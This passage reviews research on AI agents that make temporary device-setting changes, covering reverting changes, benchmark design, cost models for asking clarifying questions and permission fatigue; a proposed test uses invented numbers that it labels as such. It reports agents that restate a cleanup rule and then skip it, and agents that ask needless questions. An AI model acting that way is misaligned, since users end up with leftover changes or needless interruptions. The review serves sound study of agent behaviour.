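A clock time is the simplest end condition, but older models often failed to account for time. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which the user asks about something the agent looked up earlier. After an hour, the agent should look up a stock price again, but not the radius of the Earth. At least five people judged what the agent should do in each case, and Cheng and colleagues kept only the cases with clear agreement.

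Guessing would score 50% on their measure. Without timestamps on the messages, the best model scored just over 55%, and with timestamps none scored above 65%. An agent asked to turn off notifications "for an hour" has an easier job, because it only has to compare two clock times, not judge how fast something changes. But it does have to think to check the time. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces, although the right decision depended on elapsed time.

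Newer models check the time, but some then fail to act on it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user books an event such as a medical check-up for 6 May and returns to the conversation on 5 June to ask how to plan the evening. The old notes include an instruction to prepare for the check-up. A suitable answer would leave out the preparation but not assume that the user attended.

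Su and colleagues collected 346 such answers from four models that show their reasoning. In 342 of them, the reasoning included the fact that the date had passed. Yet 120 answers treated the event as upcoming, including 116 in which the reasoning had the date right. This mismatch occurred in 58 of 87 answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and in none of 84 from the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The models made this mistake less often when they received more explicit information. Putting the current date in the user's message reduced it from 71 to 28 out of 118 matched cases. A note stating that the event's date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 out of 123.

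These were invented conversations in Chinese, and the models gave advice rather than changing settings. Still, the results suggest that a note such as "the meeting has ended" would help an agent more than access to a clock. The user's new message also gave the models a cue to check the date, but an agent gets no such message when an hour without notifications ends.

Some end conditions can't be detected by checking the time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested eight models over a simulated week with 80 decision points. The models had to carry out delayed tasks, such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opened. Some cues appeared only if the model checked a source such as email. Even when reminded every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking, the models completed only 15.8% of the tasks that depended on these cues.

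An agent waiting for a call or a slideshow to end faces a similar problem if it has to keep checking. On a real device, the operating system can often report when either one ends, so the low score applies mainly to agents that have to remember to check.

### Reverting at the right time

Liu and Gabriel's best set-up scored 65.1% on a measure that penalizes both missed tasks and actions taken when they weren't due. Set-ups that missed fewer tasks often also acted more when nothing was due. An agent that acted too early with notifications would turn them back on in the middle of the meeting. The models in this test were active all week and were given each delayed task explicitly. An agent on a device may have to infer that the user wants a reversal, and may have stopped running long before the reversal is due.

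A model can also recall that something is switched off but fail to mention it. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give reminders unprompted. In one part of the benchmark, a user disables a security check while debugging, and the model should mention this before the software is released. When asked directly about earlier facts in the test conversations, leading models answered about 98% correctly, even in very long conversations. Their unprompted reminders became much less reliable as the conversations grew longer.

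Reminding the user every time isn't a solution either. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning gave 98% of the reminders that were due when the user made no other request at the same time. But when the problem had already gone away, for instance because the user had restored the security setting, it correctly stayed silent only 44% of the time. An agent with the same habit might "restore" a setting the user has since chosen for another reason. (The benchmark scores reminders, so it doesn't show how often a model would change the setting itself.)

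Agents can fail to clean up even when instructed to. Zhou and colleagues collected preferences from one user's work with coding agents, including a request to remove debugging files before finishing. They added these to the agents' instructions and checked whether six models followed them in new tasks. On average, the models passed 55% of the checks. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it. The average rose to 70% when the rules had explicit criteria and a checker compared the agent's work with them.

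The exact rates depend on what this one user wanted, but they show that an agent told to clean up can still leave things behind. When a user only implies the cleanup, as in "turn on dark mode for this screenshot", it is probably easier to miss.

A late reversal also can't undo what happened in the meantime. In Wang and Qi's experiment, the revised instructions changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, and restoring the old instructions couldn't change those outcomes. Similarly, turning notifications back on at midnight doesn't help a user who missed an important call that afternoon.

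### Why checking the final state isn't enough

Many benchmarks score an agent by the state it leaves behind. In the airline tasks that Wang and Qi used, for example, a program compares the final database with the correct one. This comparison works for booking a flight, but not for a change that should end after the agent has finished.

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn off notifications for a two-hour meeting that is just starting, and the agent finishes its work within a minute.

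| What the agent does | Notifications when the agent finishes | Notifications after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Turns them off and schedules the reversal | Off | On |
| Turns them off and does nothing more | Off | Off |
| Turns them off, then back on before finishing | On | On |

Only the first agent does what the user wants. If the benchmark requires notifications to be off when the agent finishes, the first two agents pass. If it requires them to be on, only the third passes, although its user will get notifications throughout the meeting. No check of this setting at the end of the run can pass only the first agent.

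When a temporary change should end during the run, as when the user wants dark mode on only for a screenshot, the final state can show whether the agent reverted it. The benchmark then has to count the original setting as correct. If it requires dark mode to be on at the end because the user asked for it, it will fail an agent that correctly turns it off again. An agent that never turned dark mode on would also leave the display in the correct state, so the benchmark also has to check that the screenshot is dark.

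In the meeting example, a benchmark could check the setting when the agent finishes, then move the simulated clock forward two hours and check again. That would identify the first agent, but it wouldn't show whether the second agent misread the request or failed to act on it.

### A test of reading alone

To distinguish misreading a request from failing to act on it, researchers could give a model requests that differ only in the duration cue. Before the model carries out each request, they could ask it how long the user wants the change to last. The following design is a proposal, and all its results are invented.

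The four requests are "turn on dark mode", "turn on dark mode for this screenshot", "turn on dark mode for now" and "turn on dark mode from now on". In each case, the display starts in light mode and the user takes a screenshot a minute after the request. The agent then gets another turn, in which the simulated device shows that the screenshot is saved and what the old setting was. The agent needs only one action to switch back. This makes the later steps as easy as possible, so they should cause few failures.

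Many people would judge the same requests, but each person would see only one version so that they don't compare the cues. They would choose whether the user wants dark mode until the screenshot is saved, until some later time, or until the user decides otherwise. They could also choose "can't tell". The model would get the same options. The options need to be the same for every version, which they were not in Huang and Cakmak's first study.

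Suppose 100 people judge each request and the model handles each one 100 times.

| Request | People who answer "until the screenshot is saved" | Runs in which the model gives that answer | Runs in which the model turns dark mode off |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn on dark mode" | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| "... for this screenshot" | 95 | 96 | 40 |
| "... for now" | 40 | 45 | 8 |
| "... from now on" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

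With "for this screenshot", the model leaves dark mode on in 60 runs, which is unwanted persistence. It misread the request in only 4 runs, so in at least 56 of the 60 it gave the right answer and then didn't act on it. Another model might also turn dark mode off in 40 runs but give the right answer in only 42. The two would have the same failure rate, but the second would mainly need to read requests better.

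The unqualified request and "from now on" test whether the model reverses a change the user wanted to keep. It did so in 3 runs with the unqualified request and in none with "from now on". Without these two wordings, a model that always switched back would get a perfect score. People disagree about "for now", so neither switching back nor leaving the change in place should count as an error. It is more useful to compare the model's answers with the spread of human answers, and the two are close in this example. Cheng and colleagues dropped the cases on which people disagreed, leaving 3,016 of 5,592, but doing that here would remove "for now", the phrase that most needs study.

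Asking about duration could itself prompt the model to switch back, so researchers should repeat the test without the question. If the model then turns dark mode off in only 10 runs instead of 40, the question made a difference. That would be a failure to notice the cue, even though the model's answers were almost all correct, because the model can interpret the cue when asked about duration but often doesn't use it otherwise.

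One set of four requests shows only how a model handles dark mode. The test would also need settings such as airplane mode and text size, because people may judge the same unqualified request differently for those settings.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 192 instructions with matched wording, phrasing each behaviour in eight ways. But they fixed the correct answers when they wrote the instructions, so the results can't show where people disagree. They also tested whether the model sorted the instructions correctly, but didn't have it act on the same ones. Adding human judgments and a matching action for each instruction would make it possible to distinguish misreading from failing to act in coding agents, though testing device settings would require new requests.

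## What an agent should do when the wording is unclear

Some requests stay unclear however carefully an agent reads them. A user who says "Make the text bigger, I can't read this" may want larger text for one message or permanently. Suppose the agent enlarges the text throughout the phone, and a minute later the user closes the message. The agent can leave the text large or restore the old size, telling the user either way, or it can ask. It could also have zoomed in on just that message instead. For some other kinds of change, an agent could choose a setting that expires on its own.

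| Option | If the user wanted a temporary change | If the user wanted a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the change and say so | They have to undo it, but know it is there | They have nothing more to do |
| Revert and say so | They have nothing more to do | They have to ask for it again |
| Use a scoped tool | The effect usually ends when they close the document or application | They need the tool again next time |
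| Use a setting that expires | The device reverts the change, perhaps at slightly the wrong time | The change disappears, perhaps without warning |
| Ask | They get what they want after answering a question | They get what they want after answering a question |

### Comparing the costs

Leaving a change in place does harm only if the user wanted it to be temporary, and reverting does harm only if they wanted it to last. Let $p$ be the probability that they wanted a temporary change, $H_P$ the harm of unwanted persistence, $H_R$ the harm of unwanted reversal, and $c$ the cost of a question in time and attention. On average, leaving the change costs $pH_P$, reverting it costs $(1-p)H_R$, and asking costs $c$. The agent should ask when

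$$c < \min\big(pH_P,\ (1-p)H_R\big)$$

and otherwise take the cheaper of the other two options.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $p$ is 0.4 for the larger text. Unwanted persistence has a harm of 3, because less fits on each screen until the user finds the setting. Unwanted reversal has a harm of 6, because the user can't read the next message. Asking a question has a harm of 1. The expected harm is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for leaving the text large, 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 for restoring the old size, and 1 for asking, so asking is narrowly the best choice.

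A notice with an undo button can make leaving the text large better than asking. If the agent shows "Text is now larger in all apps. Undo", a user who didn't want that can reverse it with one tap. Suppose this cuts the harm of unwanted persistence from 3 to 1, and reading the notice adds 0.1. The expected harm of leaving the text large is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.5, half that of asking. The notice is less of a burden because only users who want the old size back have to respond to it, whereas everyone has to answer a question.

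Suppose the user asked the agent to turn off the firewall, and nothing in the context suggests for how long. The numbers are the same as before, except that unwanted persistence now has a harm of 100, because the laptop stays exposed on every network it joins. Leaving the firewall off has an expected harm of 40, or about 13 if a notice removes two thirds of it, as it did for the text. The expected harm is 3.6 for turning the firewall back on and 1 for asking, so the agent should ask.

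If the agent can't ask, and gives no notice, it should revert when $pH_P$ is greater than $(1-p)H_R$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{H_R}{H_P + H_R}$$

For the larger text, the threshold is 6/9, so the agent should restore the old size only if it is more than 67% sure that the user wanted a temporary change. For the firewall, the threshold is 6/106, or about 6%. The probability that an unqualified request is temporary is hard to estimate, but a rough guess is good enough for the firewall, because the agent should restore the old setting at any probability above about 6%.

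A notice also helps when the agent reverses a change. If "I've put the text back to its old size. Make it larger again" cuts the harm of an unwanted reversal from 6 to 2, asking about text size is never the better choice. The choice is hardest when $p$ is two thirds, and even then the expected harm of leaving or reverting the change with a notice is only about 0.77. So for small changes that are easy to undo, an agent should normally act and say what it did.

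The idea of weighing an interruption against its benefit is much older than language-model agents. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz discussed how to combine automation with direct control, using LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings. He proposed models that compare expected benefits to decide whether software should start a service. But applying such models to device settings requires numbers that nobody seems to have. *LHAW*, a 2026 study of long tasks with missing information, found that current agents have no robust way to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption, but it did not measure how much interruptions burden the user.

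### When to ask

An agent that asks "For how long?" before enlarging the text delays a change the user needs now. The agent usually doesn't need the answer until the user is done with whatever they needed the larger text for. By then the user has seen the larger text and may know whether they like it, so "Keep the larger text?" is easier to answer than "For how long?"

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied the timing of such checks in multi-step tasks. Seven of the eight people in their first study disliked checking only at the end, because one early mistake could spoil everything after it. They then built a model that places checks where they should save the most time, counting the time a user needs to confirm a step, find an error, correct it and redo the work. Of 48 people who tried both approaches, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check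 at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with them.

That is a good reason to check early when later steps depend on the answer. Later steps usually don't depend on how long a change should last, because the rest of the task goes the same way whether or not the text will shrink again tomorrow. But it makes sense to ask first when the answer affects how the agent makes the change. For example, if a user wants to let a program through the firewall, the agent may have to choose between a rule that disappears at the next restart and one that stays.

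An agent that asks later also has to pick a moment when the user can answer. Someone who has just finished a presentation may still have their screen on the projector, so the agent can wait until they disconnect before asking about their notifications.

### Scoped tools and settings that expire

If the agent can use a tool that affects only the immediate problem, it often doesn't need to know whether the user wants a lasting change. For example, it can zoom in on the one message the user can't read. A wrong guess then does little harm, because there is nothing to undo if the user needed help only once, and a user who wanted larger text everywhere can read the message and still ask for that.

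But a narrow change doesn't always end by itself. Many browsers remember the zoom level for each website, so a page that an agent enlarges on Monday will still be enlarged on Friday.

Some systems let a change expire on its own. Many phones can silence notifications for an hour or let an app use the owner's location once. In firewalld, a Linux program for managing the firewall, a rule disappears at the next restart unless someone makes it permanent. Coding agents offer similar choices for permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what agents may do, notes that Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish between approving an action once and giving broader permission for a session or longer.

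Expiring settings are very useful because the device reverts the change itself, and the agent only has to choose the right option at the start.

But the built-in end may not match the one the user has in mind. A firewall rule that lasts until the next restart could stay in place for five weeks on a laptop that its owner only puts to sleep. A one-hour timer runs out ten minutes before the end of a 70-minute meeting. If the user's notifications were already off with no end time, replacing that setting with a one-hour timer could turn them on when the hour is up, so the agent still has to check the baseline first.

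If the agent doesn't know whether the user wants a change to last, it should consider what would happen if the change expired unnoticed. A firewall exception, a shared location or a permission can usually expire safely, because the worst result is that something stops working and the user asks again. But the agent shouldn't guess that a change that adds protection is temporary. If it blocked a suspicious program only until the next restart, the user would then be less safe without knowing it.

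### For and against automatic reversal

When no scoped or expiring tool fits and the agent thinks the user probably wanted a temporary change, there is a case for reverting the change without being asked. The user either chose the old setting or was used to it, and they may forget that it changed or never have known. The agent that made the change is best placed to remember the old value and can restore it in a second.

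Critics of automatic reversal can reply that it is a second action nobody requested. The request "turn on dark mode for this screenshot" does include the reversal, but "make the text bigger" does not, and a user whose text shrinks overnight may think the phone is broken. If the user has changed the setting again in the meantime, the agent would also overwrite that choice.

An agent can avoid overwriting such a choice by reading the setting again before reverting it, and restoring the old value only if the setting still holds the value the agent gave it. For example, an agent raises the volume from 30 to 80 for a film, and the user lowers it to 50 halfway through. After the film, the agent finds 50 instead of 80, so it leaves the volume alone rather than setting it back to 30.

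The agent should check each value separately when a change covers several. If it silenced 60 apps for a meeting and the user has since changed two of them, it can restore the other 58.

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a similar protection into TaskVM, a system that supervises agents working across several applications. If someone else edits a value while the agent is working, TaskVM marks the conflict and lets the user decide, instead of letting the agent silently overwrite the edit. This makes sense for a shared document, where two people may want different things, but when the user moves a volume slider on their own phone, the agent can accept the latest setting.

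Comparing values isn't enough when a setting has only two options. Suppose the user asks for an hour without notifications, turns them back on early, and then turns them off for the night before the hour is up. The setting again holds the value the agent gave it, so the check passes and the agent turns notifications on when the hour ends. To avoid this, the agent would have to know that someone has changed the setting since, either from a log on the device or by watching for changes. If it can't know, it could show a short notice beforehand, such as "Notifications come back on at 4:00. Keep them off?"

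Overlapping requests cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent turns off notifications for a call from 2:00 to 3:00, and at 2:30 the user asks for them to be off during a presentation that ends at 4:00. If the agent treats the requests separately, it will turn notifications back on at 3:00, in the middle of the presentation. It will also record "off" as the baseline for the presentation, because notifications were already off at 2:30. The agent should keep the original baseline and a list of the reasons for the change, and restore notifications when the last reason has ended.

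Restoring a setting doesn't always undo its effects. Yang and colleagues sort actions into three kinds. Some are reversible, such as clearing a box on an unsubmitted form. Others can be partly made up for by a further action, such as a mistaken message followed by a cancellation. The rest are irreversible, such as a completed payment. A single setting can involve more than one kind. The agent can turn off location sharing at any time, but Ana has already seen where the user was. An agent that estimates the harm of leaving a setting changed should therefore include what could happen while it stays changed.

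There is little evidence on how well agents reverse a change when users ask them to. TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials. Two simpler agents that used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 0 of 3 and 0 of 5 trials, but they had no command for restoring anything. These samples are too small to support a success rate, but they suggest that giving an agent such a command helps. Because of all its checking, TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long on its tasks as the agent that worked directly from screenshots. Reading one setting before restoring it would add far less time.

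People also disagree about what a good repair looks like. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, annotators compared 1,130 pairs of plans for repairing damage an agent had caused. They tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even if these were less thorough. That favours restoring the one setting the agent changed over resetting a whole page of settings. But two people judging the same pair agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The plans dealt with much worse problems than a changed text size, so this is only a hint, but a single policy on automatic reversal probably won't suit everyone.

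### What OpenAI asks of its models

Several provisions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) are relevant to temporary changes, though none is specifically about restoring settings.

OpenAI wants its models to consider what a user plausibly wants as well as what they literally say, using context and the user's history where available. This supports turning dark mode off after the screenshot. But a model also mustn't pursue goals in ways that the instructions don't state or logically require. That would count against shrinking the text again for a user who just asked for larger text.

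When a request is ambiguous, the agent should assume the user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. If the intent is still unclear, it should make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask when appropriate. For example, it could leave the text large and show a notice saying so.

For agents that take real actions, OpenAI also prefers steps that are easy to reverse, especially ones the assistant can reverse without extra work from the user. An agent that saves the old text size and offers to restore it meets this standard better than one that explains where to find the setting. The agent should also plan for a crash or a sudden stop, for example by recording what it did and how to undo it.

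OpenAI also wants models to minimise "bad surprises", which it defines as unexpected, durable negative outcomes that the user might not have agreed to. A firewall that stays off for a month is an example. The agent can make that outcome less unexpected by telling the user the firewall is off, and less durable by setting the change to expire.

Delayed reversals are harder under the Model Spec because every agreement between an assistant and its user about what the assistant may do includes a time limit. After that, the assistant stops acting until the user confirms a new agreement. If the limit is an hour away and the meeting lasts two hours, the agent can't wait until the meeting ends to turn notifications back on. It would have to schedule the reversal on the device before the limit, and should probably tell the user this when they agree on the task.

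Two models could follow all of this and still treat the same request differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidance on side effects as a list of considerations to balance against other aims, such as finishing quickly. It also says that the Model Spec is partly a target, usually zero to three months ahead of how the models behave. Anthropic likewise warns that its Claude models might not always live up to the constitution it wrote for them. Finding out how an agent actually behaves therefore requires testing it, though such documents are useful for judging what it should do.

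### Whether questions help

People often leave out what seems obvious to them, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out, so they may find a question about it silly. For example, someone who asks an agent to mute their phone in a cinema won't welcome the question "For how long?"

Agents do worse when instructions leave out details. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt desktop tasks from OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, three times each. When they rewrote the instructions to make clear what counted as success, the share of tasks that an agent completed all three times rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Kimi 2.5 it rose only from 35.7% to 38.2%.

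The researchers took the missing details from the programs that grade the tasks, so these gains show the benefit of perfect answers. An agent that asks its own questions must first notice what is missing, and it may get a vague reply.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also let agents retry after a failure, up to five times. When a simulated user told it what was wrong, GPT-5 completed 63.2% of the tasks in all three runs, compared with 55.7% when it could retry without feedback. This somewhat supports acting first and letting the user correct the result, provided the action is easy to undo.

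Some agents fail on ambiguous instructions if they can't ask questions. On the phone tasks in *AmbiBench* (2026), AutoGLM succeeded on 65.2% of detailed instructions and none of the ambiguous ones. Fairy, which was weaker at carrying out tasks but could ask questions, did better than the leading agents on the ambiguous instructions.

However, simply making an agent ask doesn't work. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the requests for 74 web tasks in the words of invented people, such as a retired person or a busy manager. The same model answered the agent's questions in character. Across nine agents, the average share of requirements met fell from 68.9% with the original wording to 44.1% with the rewritten requests.

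Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before it acted. This didn't improve its score on the rewritten requests, which went from 43.4% to 42.1%. One reason is that agents asked about the wrong things. In the main experiment, only 24% of the 609 questions that the nine agents chose to ask concerned a requirement the user had left out.

Another reason is that missing information explains only some of the lower scores. Of the runs that did worse than with the original wording, 17.1% lost points solely because of something the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the user had mentioned the requirement and the agent tried to meet it but got it wrong. An agent that knows a change is temporary but fails to revert it would belong to this larger group, and asking how long the change should last would not help it.

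A question can also prompt users to state a preference they wouldn't otherwise have cared about. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask about the originally worded tasks that involved taking an action, its score fell from 58.3% to 47.2% because the simulated user replied with new conditions. The grading didn't include those conditions, so the agent may have served this user better than its score suggests. Still, the same could happen with duration. A user with no limit in mind might respond to "How long do you want larger text?" with "an hour, I suppose", and then be annoyed when the text shrinks. "Keep the larger text until you change it?" is a safer question because it offers the lasting change as a normal answer.

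Other tests have found that agents ask either too few questions or too many. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents seldom asked when a request left its limits unclear, such as which changes needed approval. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, found that adding a separate stage for questions raised the success rate but also the share of questions that were unnecessary. Some of the details missing from its tasks were in the user's history, so an agent should check there before asking. The history may also indicate how long a change should last. If the user has asked for captions every Tuesday and turned them off after every lecture, the next request is probably temporary too.

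Training can improve the decision to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 83.95% of cases across vague and clear instructions. The test covered missing details of every kind, so an agent might be better or worse at noticing when an instruction doesn't say how long a change should last.

### How frequent questions lose their value

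The decision rule assumes that users read the question and answer it truthfully. Users stop doing this if an agent asks too often. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people who use AI agents how they deal with permission requests. Only 3 said they read the requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. OpenAI's reason for not asking users to confirm trivial actions is also that they may get into the habit of confirming everything.

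This habit has already contributed to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that how users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information, often because it showed a command instead of its effect.

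When an agent asks about a setting, it should therefore describe the effect. "Re-enable the firewall service?" is easy to dismiss, but "Your laptop is accepting connections from other people on this network. Turn protection back on?" gives the user a reason to stop and think.

An agent should also be careful about inferring preferences from quick answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approvals may come from tiredness and deadlines, so they aren't good evidence of what people prefer. A user who taps "Keep" on five notices in a row may like all five changes or may just want to get back to work. An agent that concludes the user always wants changes to last could stop reverting the ones they meant to be temporary.

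Offering permissions with limits may help. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system that lets people set boundaries on what an agent may do and doesn't ask again about actions within them. People gave permissions of limited scope 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as without it. For settings, a user could say once that the agent may always restore the display after a screenshot, and the agent wouldn't ask again.

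The agent's default when nobody answers matters most for dangerous settings. Suppose users dismiss 30% of questions unread, and each question carries a loss of 1 whether or not they read it. If the agent leaves the change in place when a question is dismissed, asking about the larger text has an expected loss of 1 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 1.36, slightly more than the 1.2 for leaving the text large without asking. Asking about the firewall has an expected loss of 1 + 0.3 × 40 = 13, far more than the 3.6 for turning it back on without asking. But if the agent turns the firewall back on when it gets no answer, the expected loss from asking is only 1 + 0.3 × 3.6, or about 2.1, and asking is again the best choice.
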